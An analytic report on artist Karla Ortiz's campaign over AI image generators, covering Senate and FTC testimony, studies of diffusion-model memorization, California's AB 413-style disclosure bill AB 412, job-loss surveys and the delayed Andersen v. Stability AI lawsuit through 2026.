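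Sag also accepted that the harm to Rutkowski was "very real", since imitations were crowding his paintings out of search results. He suggested that companies could replace artists' names in the training captions with general descriptions, or block the names of living artists in prompts. Ortiz thought users could easily get around prompt filters. Users would find it harder to get around changed captions, which would also address much of her complaint about names without a new law.

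Much therefore depends on how often generators copy. Brooks (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, told the subcommittee flatly that a model does not store its training data. A few pages later he described "overfitting", a defect that can let a determined user produce a lookalike of an existing work. Ortiz had found a franker statement from his company, Stability AI. When it announced a music generator in September 2022, the company warned that such models were "prone to memorization and overfitting" and that training one on copyrighted music could cause legal trouble.

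The main study at the time was *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022). They prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 9,000 random pictures from a LAION subset of 12 million, then searched the subset for the closest match to each result. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a lot of copying in that group. Some repeated both an object and its background, others only a background. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt reproduced a particular sofa from the training data about a fifth of the time.

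Ortiz described the 1.88% as "high fidelity reproductions", which is too strong for a borrowed background. She then quoted a sum by the artist Christopher Bretz about Lensa, a portrait app that used Stable Diffusion. Lensa had about 25 million downloads and gave each user 50 trial images:

25,000,000 × 50 × 0.0188 = 23,500,000

The multiplication is correct, and Bretz concluded that 23.5 million pictures might be very similar to training data. He called this "napkin math" and warned that Lensa's focus on portraits might skew the result, and Ortiz included both caveats.

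They were needed because the sum assumes that everyone who downloaded Lensa made all 50 pictures and, more importantly, because the 1.88% depends on the prompts. Somepalli and colleagues used captions from the training data, and they warned that these sometimes contain key phrases tied to particular images, which may raise the rate. Lensa's users wanted portraits of themselves, so nobody can work out Lensa's rate from this study.

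The study could also have missed a lot of copying. Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data. (Ortiz's footnote has ".06%", which is ten times too low.) Stable Diffusion could reproduce *The Scream*, but the painting was not in the part they searched. The result can't be scaled up to the full training data either, because if 0.6% of the data accounts for 1.88% of pictures, all of it would account for more than 300%. The study does establish that Stable Diffusion sometimes copies, and too often to ignore.

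Its closest copies came from images that appeared about 34 times on average in the training data, compared with about 12 times for a random image. That fits one of Ortiz's exhibits, a Midjourney picture that she set beside Steve McCurry's famous photograph "Afghan Girl". Her own paintings and McKernan's are probably less exposed to this kind of copying because fewer people have reposted them. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews evidence that training on captions matters about as much as repetition, and that copying is much less frequent in models that don't use text.

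Ortiz also wrote that a generator "cannot create anything it has not already seen in its training data." Taken literally, this is false. Somepalli and colleagues found that a model trained on 300 photographs of faces copied them blatantly, while a model trained on the whole collection made faces that were similar to the originals but not identical. They found no detectable copying in typical pictures from large models. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) also distinguishes copying from creating. It defines memorization as reproducing near-identical training images and treats combining several concepts in one picture as a separate subject.

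A generator can do nothing without pictures to learn from, and people made most of those pictures. This weaker version of Ortiz's claim is enough for her argument about fairness. In August, though, she went further and wrote that there was a "plausible argument" that every picture a generator makes infringes the rights of everyone whose work is in its training data. She acknowledged that some people rejected this as impossibly broad. They have a good case, since her argument would cover even pictures that resemble nobody's work in particular.

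### The August answers

After the hearing, Tillis sent the witnesses written questions, including whether AI companies should have to publish records of their training data. Ortiz answered that they should "always" have to, and compared this to the labels on food and medicine. Brooks wrote in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023) that developers might choose to keep their datasets closed.

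Sag's answer fell between the two. Companies would keep full records but publish only a summary, since a complete list could expose trade secrets or personal information. They would also have to provide a tool showing people whether their work was included, and a government agency could audit the data. This would give artists most of what they need from disclosure. The advantage of Ortiz's rule is that artists could check for themselves rather than rely on an auditor.

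Ortiz also opposed any statutory exemption for training, such as the EU's exemption for text and data mining. She argued that companies were already abusing the EU exemption through data laundering, and that fair use was enough for genuine researchers. Sag was open to a limited "safe harbor" to protect companies that took steps such as removing duplicates from their data.

Her most radical proposal was the "immediate taxing of all companies that replace jobs with any form of generative AI." She did not give a rate, say who would receive the money, or explain how an official would decide that a company had replaced a worker with AI. In the same answers, she was wary of mandatory AI labels because she doubted that anyone could measure how much of a work was AI-made. The tax would face a similar difficulty, because a studio that hires two artists instead of three may have several reasons for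 doing so.

Ortiz distinguished two meanings of "style": a general approach, such as surrealism or fantasy art, and the individual way one artist works. She had learned general approaches from others and was happy for others to learn them from her. Her name, she wrote, would have no effect in a generator if nobody had trained it on her pictures. She accepted that copyright did not protect her style in either sense, and asked instead for a federal right of publicity, so that artists could stop companies from profiting from their names.

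This demand had the most support among the other witnesses. Harleston and Sag both called for a federal right of publicity, and Brooks said that Congress might consider strengthening the laws on misuse of a person's likeness. But they were mainly thinking of faked voices and faces, and Brooks wanted to leave room for "free experimentation with style". Rao came closest to Ortiz by proposing a right against impersonation that would cover an artist's style as well as likeness. It would apply to people who intentionally used AI to impersonate an artist for commercial gain, whereas Ortiz's complaint was mainly about the companies that had trained their generators to associate her name with her work.

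## What the artists did next and what became of their demands, late 2023 to December 2026

Ortiz next took her case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. On October 4, 2023, the FTC held an online roundtable with twelve people from the creative professions, including a screenwriter, a novelist and the head of a voice actors' association. Ortiz spoke for herself and Steven Zapata for the Concept Art Association. No AI company took part, unlike at the Senate hearing, where Brooks had represented one.

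Ortiz may have helped bring about the FTC roundtable. In *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies- Year 2*, an appeal to donors, the Concept Art Association wrote that its lobbyist had arranged a meeting with FTC privacy officials at Ortiz's request, and that the roundtable came later. FTC staff gave a broader reason, that the agency wanted to hear from people policymakers usually overlook. The meeting is probably a better explanation for the presence of two concept artists among the twelve speakers than for the roundtable itself.

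The FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023) includes Ortiz's remarks, many of which repeated her Senate testimony. One new point was that opt-out forms often ask artists to list which of their works a company used, although the company keeps that information secret. With hundreds of models on the market, she said, opting out of each would be "a full-time job." She also urged regulators to consider algorithmic disgorgement for any product built on data taken without consent, credit or compensation. Without urgent measures, she expected the "diminishing or outright destruction of most, if not all creative professional livelihoods."

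The FTC was a sensible place to ask for disgorgement because it had already brought cases over training data. It had accused Amazon and its subsidiary Ring of violating customers' privacy by training algorithms on their voice recordings and home security videos. Those recordings were private, but artists had posted most of their pictures publicly, so the agency would have needed a different legal theory for Stable Diffusion.

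In December 2023, FTC staff wrote that training on protected work without the creator's consent, or selling output that mimics the creator, "may constitute" unfair competition or a deceptive practice, especially if it exploits the creator's reputation. They added that conduct could break the FTC's rules even if other laws allowed it, and cited a 1937 ruling that copyright does not give anyone a license to compete unfairly. This theory fits Andersen's complaint better than copyright does, because a company can exploit her reputation without copying any particular drawing.

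The report was only a staff opinion, however. The staff concluded that many of the speakers' concerns lay outside the agency's jurisdiction, and they recast Ortiz's objections to opting out as questions for further research. The report did not commit the agency to the opt-in rule or the deletion of models that she had asked for.

The roundtable also returned to who should consent to training on a picture that a studio owns. Zapata warned that a studio could train a model on decades of an employee's work and keep "a free and tireless replica of you". He wanted such training regulated but did not say how. John August of the Writers Guild of America proposed extending consent and payment to artists who don't own the copyright in their work. His union had just won some protection without a new law. After a strike of nearly five months, studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that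 they could not require writers to use it.

### The second fundraiser

The Concept Art Association asked donors for $271,904 to pay for a second year, including another $187,500 for a lobbyist in Washington. (Its own figures come to $271,094, so it seems to have swapped two digits.) The page shows $41,930 from 490 donations, about 15% of the target. Its first appeal had raised $285,560 from roughly ten times as many donations. The average donation rose by more than half, to about $86.

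Support had shrunk, even allowing for second-year gifts made through the old page. The new money and the $12,366 left over from the first year would together have paid the lobbyist for about three and a half months, with nothing left for travel or events.

### The forecast of lost jobs

In the first year the association had also helped commission a study of AI's effect on creative jobs, along with the Animation Guild (a union), the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. All four stood to benefit from a high estimate of that effect, but the consulting firm they chose surveyed managers, who had less reason to exaggerate the threat to artists.

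*Future Unscripted* (2024), by CVL Economics, estimated that AI would disrupt about 203,800 US jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the jobs in that industry. In late 2023, the firm asked 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries what percentage of jobs they expected AI to consolidate or replace over the next three years. It turned their answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and combined the scores with employment data.

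The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained that a job counts as "disrupted" if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant amount of its tasks. An artist who lost some duties but kept working, as Ortiz had on three productions, could therefore be counted. CVL Economics acknowledged that the 204,000 disrupted jobs would not necessarily all be lost, though elsewhere it called the same jobs "displaced". It did not estimate how many new jobs AI might create, and it left out freelancers such as McKernan.

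Another of its headline figures is hard to believe. Three-quarters of respondents reported that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Yet only 25% of the firms had a generative AI program in place, and another 47% were planning or starting one. Even if all of those firms had already cut jobs, they would account for only 72%. Some respondents may have been thinking of informal use by employees, or of cuts they expected to make.

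The survey does not support Ortiz's forecast about "most, if not all" creative livelihoods, at least for the period it covered. About 15% of managers in film and television predicted displacement among illustrators, storyboard artists and animators by 2026, compared with roughly a third for sound editors and 3D modelers. But Ortiz gave no date and was describing what would happen without regulation, so her forecast could still come true.

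A 2025 survey by the research firm Luminate, summarized in Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI*, also measured expectations. Half of respondents expected AI to affect visual effects artists heavily, while 16% expected significant disruption for makeup artists. Neither survey counted people who had lost work, so both are weak evidence about what has happened to artists since 2023.

Luminate's survey is better evidence for what Ortiz had told Congress about names and styles. Nearly half of the generative AI users surveyed said they had used the tools to mimic particular creators or studios. Some imitated Shakespeare, which takes no work from a living writer, but others imitated Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

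### California's AB 412

The association had more success getting a bill introduced in California than getting one through Congress. In February 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, the AI Copyright Transparency Act, which the association sponsored with the National Association of Voice Actors and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Igelsrud (2025) wrote in *ARTISTS HAVE A BILL IN CA (AB-412) & WE NEED YOUR HELP!!!*, an appeal to petition signers, that reaching that point had taken "a little more than two years". AB 412 is the clearest legislative product of the campaign that Ortiz helped start, although she did not personally sponsor it.

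LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) gives the last version of the bill, from June 30, 2026. An artist would send a developer proof of identity and the copyright registration numbers of one or more works. Within 30 days, the developer would have to search its training data for those works, including cropped or resized copies, and send the artist a list of what it found. Each further day without an answer would be a separate violation, for which the artist could sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever was greater.

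Before suing, the artist would have to give the developer 30 days' notice, and a developer that answered in that time would owe nothing. A company could therefore have ignored every request until it received that notice.

AB 412 would have required much less than Ortiz had asked for. Bauer-Kahan told senators that it set no rules on whether or how companies could train their models, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters. Ortiz wanted companies to publish their training data, whereas the bill would have made them answer questions about it, which is closer to the search tool Sag had proposed. Artists would also have had to ask each developer separately, so Ortiz's "full-time job" objection applies here too. The bill let owners authorize someone to act for them, so an association could have eased the burden by sending requests for many artists at once.

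Two of AB 412's limits mattered to visual artists. The bill exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone could get free of charge, so a model trained entirely on LAION's data might have escaped. This exemption was partly reasonable, because artists can search a public dataset themselves. The bill also covered pictures only if their owners had put them on record with the US Copyright Office. Ortiz had asked for cheaper group registration for visual artists, which mattered here because an artist with hundreds of unregistered pictures could not have asked about any of them under the bill.

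More than 23,000 individuals supported the bill, as did the Writers Guild of America West and the state's Democratic Party. The Graphic Artists Guild argues in its *Generative AI Portal* that artists need this information to seek credit and compensation. In June 2026, supporters filled a Sacramento hearing room and overflowed into the hallway, according to The Muse's first-hand account, *Standing Strong* (2026).

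AB 412's opponents included technology trade groups and the California Chamber of Commerce, but also organizations that often defend the public's right to use creative work, such as Creative Commons and EFF. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers could not comply in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes a coalition of opponents who said the bill would expose trade secrets, hurt startups most and punish developers for failing to provide "a perfect list". They also warned that anyone who commented on a web page could sue.

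The last objection is mostly wrong, because few people register their comments with the Copyright Office. The complaint about perfection also weakened at the end of June, when the bill was amended to say that a search need only be in good faith and reasonably likely to give accurate and complete results.

The practical objection is stronger. A developer cannot tell from a registration number what a picture looks like, and under the bill, owners did not have to send a copy suitable for training. A small or watermarked copy might have been enough for a search, but the bill left that for the parties to settle.

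EFF also argued that artists didn't need the bill. In a letter to the legislature, Alajaji (2026) wrote that copyright owners already had powerful tools in federal court, as the many pending lawsuits showed. The committee's staff replied that for many artists a lawsuit was "simply out of the question", and that suing was the only way to find out whether a developer had used a particular work. The staff have the better argument, because Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz had lawyers and wide publicity and have still spent nearly four years in court without a ruling on fair use.

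Opponents also claimed that federal copyright law overrode AB 412. The committee's staff thought federal law probably did not expressly override the bill, since it neither banned training nor required payment for it. They were less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the purpose of federal law.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. That July it became a two-year bill, which meant legislators put it off until 2026. Mullin (2025) celebrated the delay in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. In June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 12 votes to none and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost.

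On August 13, California's *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026) listed the bill as "Hold in committee", without a reason. It was odd for the bill to die there, because its heading indicated that it did not need review by a fiscal committee. The legislative session has since ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) noted, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

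### The other demands

California does have a weaker disclosure rule in AB 2013, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin. It required developers to post a general summary of their training data by January 2026, including whether the data contained copyrighted work. Ortiz can learn from a summary that a company used copyrighted pictures, but not whether it used hers.

On October 12, 2023, three months after the hearing where Ortiz asked for a federal right of publicity, Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis announced a draft of the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI replicas of people. All four had questioned witnesses at the hearing, but other witnesses had also asked for such a right. The draft covered voices and likenesses, so it would do little about a generator that imitates Ortiz's paintings when a user types her name.

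The law already favored Ortiz on human authorship before she testified. The Copyright Office's position was that only works by human beings can have copyright, and a court has affirmed it, as the Graphic Artists Guild reports. It would therefore be hard to credit her with the policy.

She has made less progress on consent. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in 2025, it let copyright owners opt out of having their characters appear in videos. The Judiciary Committee's staff said that the Copyright Act contains no "it's not infringement if you didn't tell me not to" exception. Payment has become more common, and Bauer-Kahan told senators that developers were now often buying the rights to training material. But at the FTC roundtable, Zapata had complained that stock companies' funds for contributors paid only fractions of a cent per image.

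Ortiz also wanted artists to be able to sue over training. AB 412 would have let them sue only over an unanswered request, so suing over training itself still depends on copyright law and how courts apply fair use.

By June 2026, the committee's staff knew of three trial court rulings on this question, none of them about an image generator. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per covered book, and the court approved the deal in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would dilute their market, but he thought authors with such evidence would often win. In *Thomson Reuters v.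 Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected the fair use defense of Ross, which had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That case was on appeal.

*Kadrey* helps Ortiz most, even though the authors lost. Sag had told the Senate that competition with human work was not the test, but Chhabria considered it potentially decisive. To use his reasoning, artists would need evidence that has been missing from their public case, such as proof that clients bought generated pictures instead of hiring artists. *Bartz* is less useful because the authors were paid over pirated copies of their books, whereas most artists' pictures were free to view online.

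### The lawsuit

The artists will have to wait to make that argument in court. In February 2026, Judge William Orrick moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment from November 2026 to February 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026) reported. On September 28, 2026, he postponed it again, to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists requested both delays, and Stability AI opposed the second. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow any more.

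At the hearing, Orrick will consider whether the three can represent other artists as a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. The three are pursuing copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, an AI company they added to the case later. They are also suing Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026. Orrick has not set a trial date.
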